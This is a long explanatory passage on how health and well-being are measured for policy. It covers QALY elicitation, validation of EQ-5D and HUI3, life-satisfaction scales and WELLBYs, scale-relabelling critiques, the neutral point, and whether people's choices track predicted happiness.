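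*What were they thinking when providing preference measurements for generic health states?* (Feeny, Furlong and Torrance, 2018) describes how this worked for the third version of the Health Utilities Index (HUI3). Interviewers in Hamilton, Ontario, questioned 504 people and showed them the odds on a prop called a Chance Board. In some questions, the bad outcome was the worst health state in the questionnaire instead of death.

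If the QALY conditions held, the standard gamble and the time trade-off would give the same number, but the standard gamble usually gives a higher one. The patient who preferred the drug shows one way this can happen. Suppose that ten years in a certain state are worth 0.8 of ten healthy years to her. In a standard gamble, the certain option and the successful gamble last the same number of years, so the curvature of her utility doesn't affect her answer, which is 0.8. In a time trade-off, she chooses the number of healthy years *t* for which √*t* = 0.8 × √10. This is 6.4 years, which gives a value of 0.64. Her answers are consistent, but the time trade-off understates the value of the state because it assumes that her utility is proportional to years of life.

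But people also depart from expected utility itself. Most are loss averse, meaning a loss matters more to them than an equal gain. Someone who takes life in the health state as her starting point will see death as a loss and demand better odds before she gambles, which raises the standard gamble value. Giving up years in a time trade-off is also a loss, so that value rises too. We can't tell from the gap between the two values alone which is closer to what the person thinks.

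### Asking people whether their value is right

Lipman, Attema and Versteegh (2022), in *Correcting for discounting and loss aversion in composite time trade‐off*, tried to measure and remove these distortions for each person. They had 150 members of the Dutch public value six EQ-5D-5L states using the same task as the UK study. Each participant then answered questions about gambles with years of life, which measured loss aversion. They also said whether they would rather have a period of back pain earlier or later, which measured how they weighed future years.

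With ten more years of life as the starting point, 82% of participants were loss averse, and the median participant weighed losses twice as heavily as gains. Attitudes to time varied more, with about 37% giving more weight to earlier years, 49% giving more to later years, and only 13% weighing them equally. The assumption that every year counts the same therefore fit few participants, although it described the group's average quite well.

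The correction for loss aversion works as follows. Suppose that a participant finds ten years in a state as good as eight years in full health, so that its ordinary value is 0.8. Let λ be how much more heavily she weighs losses than gains. If she weighs all years equally, the corrected value of a state that she matches with *T* healthy years is

*H* = *T* / (10λ + (1 − λ)*T*).

With λ = 2, this gives 8 / (20 − 8) ≈ 0.67. The idea is that she would have given up more than two years if parting with them had not felt like a loss.

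For states worse than dead, the correction for loss aversion depends on what the participant regards as her starting point, which nobody knows. A participant who judges ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones to be as good as six healthy years gives the bad state a value of −0.4. If her starting point is the twenty-year life, loss aversion cancels out and the value stays at −0.4. If it is ten healthy years, the value falls to −0.8 when losses weigh twice as much as gains (λ = 2).

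At the end of the interview, participants saw the value that their answers implied for each state. They could accept it, or say it should be higher or lower and set a new one with a slider. The table gives mean values for four of the six states.

| Health state | From the interview | After the participant's own check | Corrected, twenty-year life as starting point | Corrected, ten healthy years as starting point |
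| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11211 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 13313 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 35332 | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 55555 | −0.68 | −0.72 | −0.94 | −3.41 |

For state 13313, which has moderate problems with self-care, usual activities and anxiety, 61 participants lowered their value and 20 raised it. For most states, a clear majority of changes went in the direction the correction predicted. This is some of the best direct evidence that time trade-off values for mild and moderate states are a little too high, because it comes from the people who gave those values.

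The size of the error is much less certain. Participants changed their values by less than the correction did. Lipman and colleagues suggest that the correction may go too far, or that participants may have stayed too close to the number on the screen. The slider also stopped at −1, and participants did not give up any actual years of life by moving it. The correction is not yet usable for the worst states, because an untested assumption about the starting point can move the value of 55555 from −0.94 to −3.41.

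### The psychometric record

Most validation of health values has used the psychological tests from Brazier and Deverill's checklist. *What is the evidence for the performance of generic preference-based measures?* (Finch, Brazier and Mukuria, 2017) gathers results on known-group validity, convergent validity and responsiveness from 30 reviews, which cover more than 180 studies of five questionnaires that produce health values.

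| Questionnaire | Reviews | Generally did well in | Did badly or inconsistently in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EQ-5D | 29 | skin and respiratory disease, diabetes, incontinence, most cancers | hearing loss, multiple sclerosis, schizophrenia, personality disorder, dementia |
| SF-6D | 12 | mental health, eye disease, multiple sclerosis | some tests in heart and respiratory disease, spinal cord injury |
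| HUI3 | 8 | hearing loss, eye disease, multiple sclerosis, mental health, cancer | some groups of cancer patients |
| AQoL | 3 | incontinence, multiple sclerosis | too few studies to judge |
| 15D | 2 | incontinence, diabetes | too few studies to judge |

The EQ-5D typically performs well but imperfectly, as it does in cancer. There it separated the relevant groups in 25 of 31 studies, correlated adequately with other measures in 12 of 17, and detected changes in health in 29 of 43. In skin disease, only 2 of 27 studies counted against it, but in hearing loss only 2 of 7 supported it, and every direct comparison favoured the HUI3.

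The likely reason is that the HUI3 has questions about hearing and vision, and the EQ-5D does not. A patient who gets a hearing aid may find it much easier to talk to her family without changing any of her five EQ-5D answers, unless she counts this under usual activities. Finch and colleagues suggest that missing dimensions may explain many of the failures. Better weights could not fix this, because they apply only to problems the questionnaire covers.

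The successes are harder to interpret, partly because many of the tests were easy. Of the studies that compared groups, 44 compared patients with the general population, which Finch and colleagues call a crude test, and nine compared age groups, income groups or similar groups, whose health may not differ in value at all. Of the 124 studies that looked at patients before and after a successful treatment, 112 reported only whether the change was statistically significant, and even a trivial change is significant in a large enough sample. Fourteen of the 30 reviews were of poor quality, mostly because they had not assessed the studies they included.

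Like the tests on children in Malawi, these tests reveal more about the questions than about the weights. Comparisons with values that people give directly, for example in a time trade-off, come closer to testing the weights, but only 32 of the 135 correlation studies made them. Four studies in schizophrenia found that the EQ-5D correlated poorly with other measures, including values given directly.

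### Hypothetical choices and real ones

A more direct test would be whether people choose the treatments that give them the most QALYs. Suppose one treatment offers ten years at a health value of 0.7, or 7 QALYs, and another offers eight years at 0.9, or 7.2. The health values predict that patients will choose the second.

A patient may choose the treatment that QALYs rank lower even if the QALY values are right. Brazier and colleagues pointed out that patients are often poorly informed and that doctors make many of the decisions. A patient's insurer may pay for only one of the treatments, and where insurance or the state pays for both, the price doesn't show how much she values the difference. She may also differ from the average person whose preferences the values represent. These problems explain why researchers have rarely tested QALYs against real choices.

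Researchers have more often tested whether people's answers to hypothetical questions predict what they do. Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, studied whether Dutch parents would have their newborns vaccinated against hepatitis B. Their discrete choice experiment used scenarios that varied in what parents knew about the risks of infection and side effects, what they had heard about a child who went to hospital after the vaccine, and whether their friends were vaccinating. Whether friends were vaccinating affected the parents' answers most.

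The researchers used the answers to predict what each parent would do in a realistic scenario. They then offered the parents the real vaccine, which was not yet part of the national programme for most babies, and checked the vaccination register to see what 247 families had decided.

| | Predicted to accept | Predicted to refuse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 191 | 17 | 208 |
| Refused | 33 | 6 | 39 |
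| Total | 224 | 23 | 247 |

The model correctly predicted the choices of 197 of the 247 families, or 80%. Predicting that every family would accept the vaccine would have been more accurate, because 84% did. The model identified 92% of the families who accepted but only 15% of those who refused. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect, was 0.09.

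The test was somewhat unfair to the method. Refusals are hard to predict when few people refuse, and the real offer differed from the hypothetical one. An ethics board had required the researchers to emphasise in their letter that insurance would cover any harm from the study, which may have frightened some parents off. Lambooij and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment on chlamydia screening, in which hypothetical and real choices agreed in 81% of cases. We can't conclude much from that figure without knowing how many people accepted screening.

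Even a perfect result in the vaccination study would not have validated QALYs, because the study tests an elicitation method and the parents' choices included no health values or lengths of life. If hypothetical choices predicted real ones well, it would be more credible that people also mean what they say in valuation interviews. But a parent's decision about a vaccine next month is much closer to ordinary life than a choice between ten years with severe pain and seven years without it.

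Using discrete choices to produce health values raises a further difficulty because the values need a zero at death. Flynn, Louviere and colleagues (2008), in *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments*, examined a survey in which people aged 65 and over judged whether various lives would be worth living. The standard statistical model assumes that a person has some chance of preferring death to any given state. Only 26% of respondents clearly met the model's assumptions, and at least 14% clearly broke them. For someone who thinks life is always worth living, the model would need an infinite gap between death and even the worst life. When the researchers varied the share of such people in the sample, the values of poor states changed so much that some could be either better or worse than death, depending on that share.

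### The public's values and patients' own

Healthy people who value an illness have to imagine what patients live with. In *Comparison of health state utility estimates from instrument-based and vignette-based methods*, Briggs, Belozeroff and Feeny (2019) compared two studies that had valued the same states of kidney disease in different ways. In one, over 3,500 patients in a drug trial filled in the EQ-5D-3L questionnaire, and researchers converted their answers into utilities using the UK's old values. In the other, 199 members of the public in Toronto read descriptions of life with the disease, including dialysis, and valued them in a time trade-off.

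For patients who had not had a heart attack, a fracture or any similar event, the first method gave a value of 0.75 and the second gave 0.60. A treatment that gave such a patient one more year of life would gain 25% more QALYs under the first method. Across all the states, one set of values explained only 29% of the variation in the other. The patients' questionnaires gave higher values on average, but they also showed a larger drop after a heart attack or fracture.

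Adaptation by the patients could explain the higher values, but the comparison cannot isolate its effect. The patients described their own health, but the weights came from the public. The two studies also used different time periods, and the EQ-5D has no question about dialysis. The comparison does show that two accepted methods can differ enough to affect a funding decision.

The choice of whose values a health service uses can greatly change a treatment's estimated benefit, and using patients' values does not always favour patients. Suppose that the public gives life in a wheelchair the value 0.5, while people who use wheelchairs give it 0.8. A cure that lasts ten years is then worth 5 QALYs by the public's values but only 2 by the patients'. A treatment that gives a wheelchair user ten more years of life, still in the wheelchair, is worth 5 QALYs by the public's values and 8 by the patients'.

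The economist Paul Dolan and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman argue that health services should give more weight to experienced utility. Because of the focusing illusion, healthy people who imagine using a wheelchair think about the wheelchair, while people who use one spend most of the day thinking about other things. But people with depression or some kinds of pain keep noticing their condition. If this is right, the public's values overstate the harm of conditions that people get used to and understate the harm of those they don't. Researchers could avoid the error by asking patients repeatedly how they feel, or by using life satisfaction as the standard.

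The usual objection is that adaptation may hide a real loss. Some adaptation clearly makes life better, as when someone who has lost her sight learns to read braille. But people may also adapt by giving up what they cared about. A keen climber who can no longer walk may stop wanting to climb and report that she is as happy as ever. A treatment that let her walk again might then show almost no benefit on a measure of feelings.

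A hedonist can accept this conclusion, but those who think that welfare includes what people are able to do will not. They might prefer a measure like ICECAP, the capability questionnaire for older people in the study by Flynn and colleagues. But ICECAP still has part of the same problem, because a lonely person who has learned to want very little could truthfully choose its best answer on relationships, "I can have all of the love and friendship that I want".

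Asking adapted patients for a time trade-off would at least show whether they still regard their condition as a loss. If the climber would give up years of life to walk again, she does, whatever she reports about her mood.

### Hausman's case against preferences

In *Valuing Health* (2015), the philosopher Daniel Hausman doubts that anyone should use preferences to value health. In a 2020 master's thesis, *A Defence of Health-Related Quality of Life Measurement Against Hausman's (2015) Critique*, Schönhuber divides Hausman's case into four claims and answers each.

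Hausman first claims that people can't make meaningful judgements about most health states. Hardly anyone has considered whether they would prefer seven years in full health to ten years with some combination of health problems, and people don't know what the combination would be like. Schönhuber replies that even biased judgements can be evidence of well-being.

The interviews partly support each side. In the HUI3 study, interviewers thought that 76% of participants had given the questions a good deal of thought, and 89% said that the ability to look after themselves had been quite or very important to their answers. But half said they had focused on just two of the eight aspects of health, although the question may have encouraged this by asking whether "one or two" had mattered more. In the Dutch study of loss aversion, the median participant changed three of her six values when she saw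 them, though the averages changed little. This suggests that individual answers are imprecise but not random. Averaging over many people will remove much of the noise, but not a mistake that most of them share, such as ignoring adaptation.

The second claim is that people's preferences between health states depend on their goals, so it would be better to measure directly how health affects those goals. A pianist and a runner will disagree about whether a hand injury is worse than a knee injury, and their reasons are more informative than their rankings. Schönhuber objects that no practical measure could take every goal into account. Researchers would also have to weigh one goal against another. If they choose the weights themselves, they need to justify them, and if they ask the public, they are relying on preferences again.

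Hausman's third claim is that answers to valuation questions reflect beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose someone who loves playing the piano wrongly believes that she could not play in a certain health state. She will give the state a low value only because of this mistake. Schönhuber defends preferences as a tool for representing choices, which need not describe what goes on in a person's mind. This defence may save the theory, but it does not help a health service decide how much the pianist would benefit from treatment. Better descriptions of health states would help, as would asking people who have lived in them.

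The fourth claim concerns changes in preferences. People who are blind or deaf often report high well-being, and some patients report lower well-being after an operation that improved their health. Hausman takes this as a sign that measuring health by its effect on well-being is mistaken in principle. Schönhuber draws a weaker conclusion. He would rely on patients' judgements, partly because living with a serious condition can change people in ways they could not have foreseen. He would use the results as one part of a broader measure of health.

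Schönhuber's position is more practical, but it gives up much of what attracted health services to QALYs, which was having a single number for all kinds of benefit. With several measures, somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

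## Life satisfaction scores tested against scale use and behaviour

Life satisfaction is another candidate for a single measure of benefit. It can reflect the effects of floods, loneliness and unemployment as well as illness, and because people rate their own lives, nobody has to imagine a life they haven't led. Researchers still have to fit weights to data, but these weights describe how much losing a job or having a house flooded changes people's ratings. The UK Treasury tells government departments how to use such estimates when deciding what to fund.

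### From survey answers to money

In HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), the unit of benefit is the WELLBY, a one-point change in life satisfaction on the 0 to 10 scale for one person for one year. The Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a randomised trial finds that a programme raises participants' life satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, each participant gains 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 WELLBYs, worth £5,200. If the effect lasted six months, the gain would be 0.1 WELLBYs, worth £1,300.

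Departments need a price for life satisfaction to weigh it against other benefits, such as shorter journeys. According to HACT's *Measuring life satisfaction*, the bottom of the price range starts from the value the government places on a QALY, and the top comes from estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction. Errors in that value or those estimates therefore carry over into the price.

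The Treasury illustrates the method with floods in the area served by Anglian Water, a water company. Researchers matched flood records to answers in a national survey and compared flooded households with others. Sewage inside the home was associated with a fall of 0.508 points in life satisfaction over six months. The estimates were then converted, in several steps, into a value per property. The table compares these values with those from surveys that asked customers about reducing flood risk.

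| Type of flood | Value from life satisfaction | Value from stated preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Water inside the home | £42,172 | £32,869 |
| Sewage inside the home | £145,220 | £101,500 |
| Sewage outside the home | £16,375 | £7,200 |

The life satisfaction values are higher by 28%, 43% and 127%. HM Treasury suggests this may be because one method used real floods and the other hypothetical risks. It warns that the two methods should agree only if people's stated preferences perfectly match what would maximise their well-being. It therefore advises analysts to ask whether the difference is plausible. This advice is reasonable, but it makes the comparison a weak test, because an analyst could find a plausible explanation for almost any gap.

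Adding up WELLBYs assumes that the steps on the scale are equal, so that a rise from 3 to 4 is worth as much as a rise from 7 to 8. It also assumes that a point means the same for everyone and that each person keeps using the scale in the same way over time. If a policy lengthens or shortens lives, the calculation also needs a neutral point, the score at which living is neither better nor worse for a person than not existing. If the neutral point is *n*, *T* extra years at a score of *s* are worth (*s* − *n*) × *T* WELLBYs.

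The method is still official. The Chancellor did not announce an update to the guidance when an MP asked in June 2026 whether she planned one (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

### Reversing a comparison by relabelling the scale

In 2019, the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang questioned the assumption that the steps on a satisfaction scale are equal. If two people use the scale alike, the one who answers 8 is more satisfied than the one who answers 7, but their answers don't show how much more. Researchers could replace the numbers from 0 to 10 with any others that keep the same order, and the new numbers would fit the answers equally well. Bond and Lang showed that some such replacement can reverse virtually any finding based on these scales.

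For example, suppose that everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answers 3 and the other half answers 10. The mean is 6 for A and 6.5 for B, so B seems better off. If we take the natural logarithm of each score, the mean is ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for A and (ln 3 + ln 10) / 2 ≈ 1.70 for B, so A now seems better off, although nobody has changed their answer. The ranking reverses because the logarithm makes the lower steps larger than the higher ones, so falling from 6 to 3 becomes a bigger change than rising from 6 to 10.

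Comparing medians would avoid the problem, because relabelling never changes which group has the higher median. But WELLBYs are totals, and a policy that greatly helped the unhappiest tenth of the population might leave the median unchanged.

Some comparisons of means also hold under any relabelling. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) give the condition that the same group must do at least as well as the other at every cut-off on the scale, meaning that at least as large a share of its members score above it. Groups A and B fail this condition because everyone in A but only half of B scores above 5, while half of B but nobody in A scores above 6. If the unhappy half of B had answered 6 instead of 3, B would do at least as well as A at every cut-off, and no relabelling could give A the higher mean.

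Bond and Lang also object that people who give the same answer may still differ in how satisfied they are. For example, people who answer 6 might be close to 7 in one group and close to 5 in another. Kaiser and Lepinteur tested this by asking people for a whole number and then for their exact position within it. The two measures gave almost the same estimates for age, income, unemployment and other characteristics, so differences between people who give the same answer are probably a minor problem.

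### How uneven the steps would have to be

Kaiser and Lepinteur accept that relabelling can reverse many results, but they ask how extreme the relabelling has to be. They measure the unevenness of the steps as

*C* = √(variance of the step sizes / largest possible variance).

*C* is 0 if all steps are equal and 1 if one step takes up the whole scale.

*C* can be small even when the steps differ greatly in size. On a scale from 0 to 10, the ten steps have an average size of 1, and the largest possible variance is 9. Suppose the five lower steps each have size 1.45 and the five upper steps each have size 0.55. The variance is then 0.45², so *C* = 0.45 / 3 = 0.15. A step in the lower half is worth 2.6 times as much as a step in the upper half, yet Kaiser and Lepinteur set the upper limit of "mild" departures from equal steps at 0.15.

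Kaiser and Lepinteur based this limit on a survey of 1,268 people in the UK. They told half of the participants to treat the steps as equal, then compared the two halves' answers, which gave a *C* of 0.105. They also asked people to rate their own height and weight from 0 to 10 and later asked for the actual measurements, which gave a *C* of 0.111 for height and 0.151 for weight. Some participants also used sliders to show how they had spaced the steps on the life satisfaction scale. Their average *C* was 0.105, and 42% said their steps were equal. Kaiser and Lepinteur consider values above 0.30 unlikely, since all of their methods would have to be badly wrong in the same direction.

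The methods give similar estimates of how uneven the steps are but differ on which steps are larger. The lower steps looked wider under the first method, while the top ones looked wider in the ratings of height. Height may also be unusually easy to rate evenly. In *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?*, a pilot study for the Happier Lives Institute, Samuelsson, Dupret and colleagues asked 128 people in the UK which incomes they would score as 0, 5 and 10. The average answers were about £12,000, £33,000 and £177,000, so the upper half of the scale covered about seven times as much money as the lower half. A few very large answers probably inflated the top figure. People may also have been thinking of how much difference the money would make to them, in which case their steps could have been more equal than they look.

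Kaiser and Lepinteur then reran the analyses in 73 well-being papers from leading economics journals, covering 28,522 estimates. For each estimate, they searched for the least uneven relabelling that would reverse it. The table gives the share of estimates they could change.

| Change in the result | With *C* below 0.15 | With any relabelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An estimate changes sign | 18% | about 60% |
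| A statistically significant estimate loses significance | 8% | 24% |
| An insignificant estimate becomes significant | 30% | 60% |

The first row covers all the estimates, most of which are for control variables that the papers did not print. The other rows cover only the estimates that the papers discussed. Among discussed estimates that were significant at the 5% level, almost none changed sign with *C* below 0.15. About 87% of those with *p*-values between 0.01 and 0.05 could lose significance under a mild relabelling, while around 95% of those with *p*-values below 0.001 stayed significant under any relabelling.

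These figures are worst cases, because an estimate counts as reversible if any relabelling within the limit reverses it. Different estimates need different relabellings, which can't all be correct, so the table does not imply that 18% of the estimates have the wrong sign. Life satisfaction is also no more vulnerable to relabelling than other survey scales that economists use. In the five top economics journals, about 41% of estimates for well-being could be reversed by some relabelling, compared with 44% to 58% for trust, attitudes to risk, political preferences and other such measures.

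The ranking of groups A and B is much easier to reverse than most significant findings, because their means are close together and B's answers are very spread out. The logarithm is a fairly strong relabelling, with a *C* of about 0.25 on a scale from 1 to 10. But on the 0 to 10 scale, the two means would be equal if the three steps from 3 to 6 were each 16% larger than average and the four steps from 6 to 10 were each 13% smaller, which gives a *C* of only 0.04.

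### Why the size of an effect is less certain than its direction

Kaiser and Lepinteur's results are good evidence against the claim that life satisfaction data can't show whether something is good or bad for people. They are much less reassuring for the Treasury, which needs to know the size of the benefit or harm.

Nine of the papers estimated the effects of both unemployment and household income. On average, unemployed people's life satisfaction was 0.39 standard deviations lower, and a rise of 1 in the logarithm of income, which multiplies income by about 2.7, went with an increase of 0.16 standard deviations. The ratio of these effects suggests that an unemployed person would need about eleven times as much income to be as satisfied as before. Under mild relabellings of the scale, the average ratio ranged from about 0, which implies no compensation, to 10, which implies 22,000 times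 the person's income. Neither extreme is believable, but the range shows how much a price based on income depends on assuming that the scale's steps are equal.

Comparing programmes without using money raises the same difficulty. Suppose one programme moves a hundred people from 2 to 3, and another moves a hundred people from 7 to 8. The Treasury's method values them equally, but if the step from 2 to 3 is 2.6 times as large as the step from 7 to 8, the first programme does 2.6 times as much good. The range from £10,000 to £16,000 doesn't allow for this, because it reflects different ways of pricing a point, each of which gives every point the same price. Departments' comparisons are more reliable when the programmes serve people who start with similar scores.

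### What people do after they answer

If the numbers people give are meaningful, they should also help predict what people do. Kaiser and Oswald (2022), in *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings*, tested this with surveys that question the same people every year in Germany, the UK and Australia. Together, the data span 1984 to 2020 and include about 700,000 yearly observations of tens of thousands of adults.

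Kaiser and Oswald looked at people's satisfaction with their home, partner, job and health, rather than with life as a whole. They then checked whether people moved house, separated, changed jobs or went to hospital in the following year. In all three countries, people with lower ratings were more likely to do so. This was still true when they controlled for income, family circumstances and other variables, and compared each person only with themselves in other years.

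The relationship was also close to a straight line, so a one-point drop in satisfaction anywhere on the scale went with a roughly similar rise in the chance of leaving. There was some curvature, which in the UK was most visible for separations, but allowing for it improved the fit only slightly, especially in the part of the scale where most answers fell.

Kaiser and Oswald also compared a single satisfaction rating with a set of socioeconomic variables, including household income, employment, education, marital status, number of children and region. The table gives the adjusted R², roughly the share of the variation in leaving that each model explained. The first number in each pair is for satisfaction and the second for the socioeconomic variables.

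| Event in the following year | Germany | UK | Australia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moved house | 0.091 / 0.089 | 0.177 / 0.173 | 0.195 / 0.220 |
| Separated from partner | 0.154 / 0.151 | 0.192 / 0.180 | 0.193 / 0.191 |
| Changed job | 0.103 / 0.090 | 0.044 / 0.020 | 0.200 / 0.186 |
| Went to hospital | 0.135 / 0.132 | 0.162 / 0.165 | 0.127 / 0.129 |

Satisfaction did better in nine of the twelve comparisons, usually by a small margin. Both models also included a separate baseline for each person, age and the year of the survey, and these may account for much of what the models explained. The socioeconomic variables included no objective measure of health, which should have favoured satisfaction in the bottom row, but it still did worse there in two countries. It is nevertheless impressive that one number did about as well as a long list of facts about a person's life, since random or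 meaningless answers would not have done so.

The straight line is weaker evidence for equal steps because it supports them only if the chance of leaving rises evenly with real dissatisfaction, and nobody knows whether it does. The lower steps may be larger, while very dissatisfied people may be more likely to lack the money or confidence to leave. These effects could cancel out and produce a straight line despite the uneven steps.

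### What leaving shows about welfare

An employee who rates her job 3 and resigns six months later was probably telling the truth about how she felt. Her resignation is also a revealed preference, so a desire theorist can take it as evidence that the rating reflects what she wants. It is less direct evidence for a hedonist, because people can be wrong about what will make them feel better.

A rating and a choice can share the same mistake. The woman who left her flat for a house with a garden might have given the flat a low score while she was looking at houses because it had no garden, and then moved for the same reason. Her score would have predicted the move without showing that the house was worth the longer commute. To find that out, researchers would need to know how she felt after moving, but Kaiser and Oswald's test covers only the decision to leave.

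The test also reveals little about people who stay. Someone may stay in a miserable marriage because she can't afford to live alone, in which case her rating would be a better guide to her welfare than her behaviour. Someone else may stay contentedly in a bad job because she has stopped expecting anything better, in which case both her rating and her behaviour could be misleading.

Going to hospital differs from the other three events because, as Kaiser and Oswald acknowledge, a doctor or relative sometimes makes the decision, and a patient may go because of an illness that also lowered her rating. Hospital visits therefore show that people's ratings of their health contain real information about it, but reveal little about what people prefer.

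Another limitation is that the test used satisfaction with particular parts of life rather than with life as a whole. People can judge whether they like their jobs more easily than they can weigh job, marriage and health against one another, as rating life satisfaction requires. It is a separate question whether people would choose the life they expect to find most satisfying.

### Whether people share a scale

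Kaiser and Oswald's most careful analysis compared each person with herself, so it can't establish that one person's 7 means the same as another's. Random differences in how people use the scale will average out in a large survey, but differences between whole groups, such as men and women or people in different countries, will cause errors. For example, the French report surprisingly low life satisfaction, and they may be less satisfied or just stricter with their scores.

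Researchers often check whether groups use the life satisfaction scale differently by asking everyone to rate the same fictional people. One of these is a happily married 40-year-old woman with a family income of about £31,400 and back pain that keeps her awake. If women consistently give her higher scores than men do, women may rate more generously, and researchers can adjust women's ratings of their own lives accordingly. Samuelsson and colleagues report that such studies usually find differences in scale use, but that these are typically too small to change the sign of an effect.

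The method works only if everyone pictures the same life when they read the description. In the pilot, 78% of participants ranked three existing descriptions in the intended order. Samuelsson and colleagues wrote three new ones with more detail about how the people in them felt, and every participant ranked those as intended. This is encouraging, though participants can agree on a ranking while imagining quite different lives.

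The pilot also asked people what they meant by the ends of the scale. For 42%, a score of 10 meant the most satisfied they personally could become, while for 34% it meant the most satisfied any human could be. A woman with a severe disability might rate her life 9 on the first definition, because it is nearly as good as it could be for her, but 6 on the second. Only 70% of people used the same kind of definition for both ends.

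The two groups' average life satisfaction was similar, but the sample was too small to rule out an important difference. People may also have invented their definitions when the survey asked for them. Definitions that stay fixed would matter less in a trial that measures changes, although a one-point change would still represent a larger change in satisfaction for someone with a wider scale. The greater danger is that the programme changes how people answer, for example if participants give higher scores out of gratitude to the organisation that helped them.

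### The score at which life stops being worth living

Even if everyone used the same scale with equal steps, a government would have to choose a neutral point before it could use WELLBYs to compare better lives with longer ones. Samuelsson and colleagues tried to locate this point with two questions. They asked all 128 participants where they would put themselves on the scale if they were exactly as satisfied as dissatisfied with their lives. The average answer was 5.3, and 70% chose 5. They also asked 79 of the participants at what level of satisfaction their own lives would stop being worth living, leaving aside effects on other people. The average answer was 1.3, and nearly half chose 0.

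This difference has large practical consequences. Suppose one programme raises the life satisfaction of a hundred people from 6 to 8 for a year, and another gives a hundred people one more year of life at 6. The first produces 200 WELLBYs regardless of the neutral point, *n*, while the second produces (6 − *n*) × 100.

| Neutral point | WELLBYs from the better year | WELLBYs from the extra year |
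| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 200 | 600 |
| 1.3 | 200 | 470 |
| 5 | 200 | 100 |
| 5.3 | 200 | 70 |

Extending life is better than improving it if the neutral point is below 4, and worse if it is above 4. The obvious choices for the neutral point, 0 and 5, are both unsatisfactory. If it is 0, nobody can report a life worse than not existing, although the interviews for health values found that people consider some states worse than being dead. If it is 5, much of the world's population has a life that is not worth living, which few of them would accept.

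Samuelsson and colleagues cite two other small surveys that also put the neutral point low. The average was about 2 among 75 people in the UK, and 0.56 in a survey of 70 people. But participants may have given low answers because they felt it was wrong to call any life not worth living, or because they imagined that their dissatisfaction would pass. Some may have thought of their families even though the question told them not to.

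The answers may also be correct. A person who cares most about happiness could be dissatisfied with her life, perhaps because her career has failed, and still enjoy most of her days. She would sensibly say that her life is worth living at a life satisfaction of 2 out of 10. But in that case life satisfaction does not fully measure her welfare, and a WELLBY leaves out some of what makes an extra year good for her. Samuelsson and colleagues conclude that researchers may have to decide which theory of well-being is correct before they can locate the neutral point.

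### Testing a scale without testing its theory

The philosophers Anna Alexandrova and Daniel Haybron object more generally that construct validation, as usually practised, lets psychologists approve a scale without anyone examining the theory of well-being behind it. A scale could pass the usual checks and still measure something other than well-being, because many things correlate with health, income and friendship.

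The Treasury's guidance is open to this objection. It begins by saying that well-being is about how people feel, but the WELLBY is based on people's judgements of their lives, which may fit a desire theory better. The guidance justifies using life satisfaction mostly on practical grounds, such as the amount of data available and the ease of comparing studies. It adds that people's judgements of their lives reflect both their emotions and how well their lives match their aspirations. This may be true, but it does not explain why the two should be weighted however each respondent happens to weight them.

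Defenders of life satisfaction scores can answer that governments have to make decisions now, and philosophers have disagreed about welfare for centuries. A person's judgment of her own life also seems relevant on every major account of welfare, since it should at least roughly reflect how she feels, whether she is getting what she wants, and whether she has friends and good health. The scores also predict whether people leave their jobs and partners, so it would be foolish to ignore them while waiting for an agreed theory.

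This answer is convincing where the accounts agree, as they do about severe pain or a flooded home. It doesn't help much with unemployment, which seems to matter far more for life satisfaction than for day-to-day feelings. A government that counts WELLBYs will give high priority to getting people into work, while one that counts feelings may not. Asking more people to rate their lives could make the estimates more precise, but it would not show which government is right.

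## Indices weighted by what people say they would choose

A government that counts WELLBYs assumes that life satisfaction captures what people want from their lives. A direct test is to ask people which of two lives they would find happier or more satisfying, and which they would choose. If the answers differ in a consistent way, people must want something that these measures leave out.

### Choosing the less happy option

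*What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?* (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012) surveyed 2,699 people in the United States, including patients in a Denver doctor's waiting room, a nationally representative telephone sample and students at Cornell University. One of its 13 scenarios offered two jobs. The first paid $80,000 a year and allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night. The second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours and allowed only 6 hours of sleep.

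On average, people's choices matched their predictions of their own well-being 83% of the time. The mismatches mostly went in one direction, whereas careless answers would have produced errors in both. Among Cornell students who expected one job to make them happier than the other, 23% expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but would take the better-paid one. Only 1% did the reverse. In all seven scenarios involving money, people favoured the money more when choosing than when predicting their happiness. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, where little besides enjoyment should matter, only 5% of answers conflicted.

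The largest gap came from a scenario based on the decisions that students had listed as most important in their lives. Asked to choose between following their passion and a more practical career, 35% expected to be happier following their passion but would choose the practical career, while only 3% did the opposite.

The Cornell students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. Of these, sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status best explained the choices that predicted happiness could not. A student's own predicted happiness was still by far the best single predictor of what she would choose.

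These choices were hypothetical, so the same economists next studied a real decision. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2014), in *Can Marginal Rates of Substitution Be Inferred from Happiness Data?*, surveyed 561 students from 23 US medical schools who had just ranked hospitals for their residency, the three to seven years of training after medical school. An algorithm uses these rankings to match students to hospitals, and students have almost no reason to misreport their preferences. The students reported their top four programmes, predicted their happiness and life satisfaction at each, and rated each on nine features.

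The timing matters because each student's ranking and predictions were based on nearly the same beliefs. A student who wrongly expected to love Boston would have made the same mistake in both, so differences between them should reflect her preferences rather than her mistaken expectations.

The students' predictions of well-being gave less weight than their choices did to a programme's prestige and to how desirable it was for their partner, and more weight to social life and to whether life would seem worthwhile during the residency. Predicted life satisfaction matched the choices more closely than predicted happiness did, even when the researchers combined predictions of happiness for the rest of the student's life. So the students were not just accepting a few hard years in return for happier ones later.

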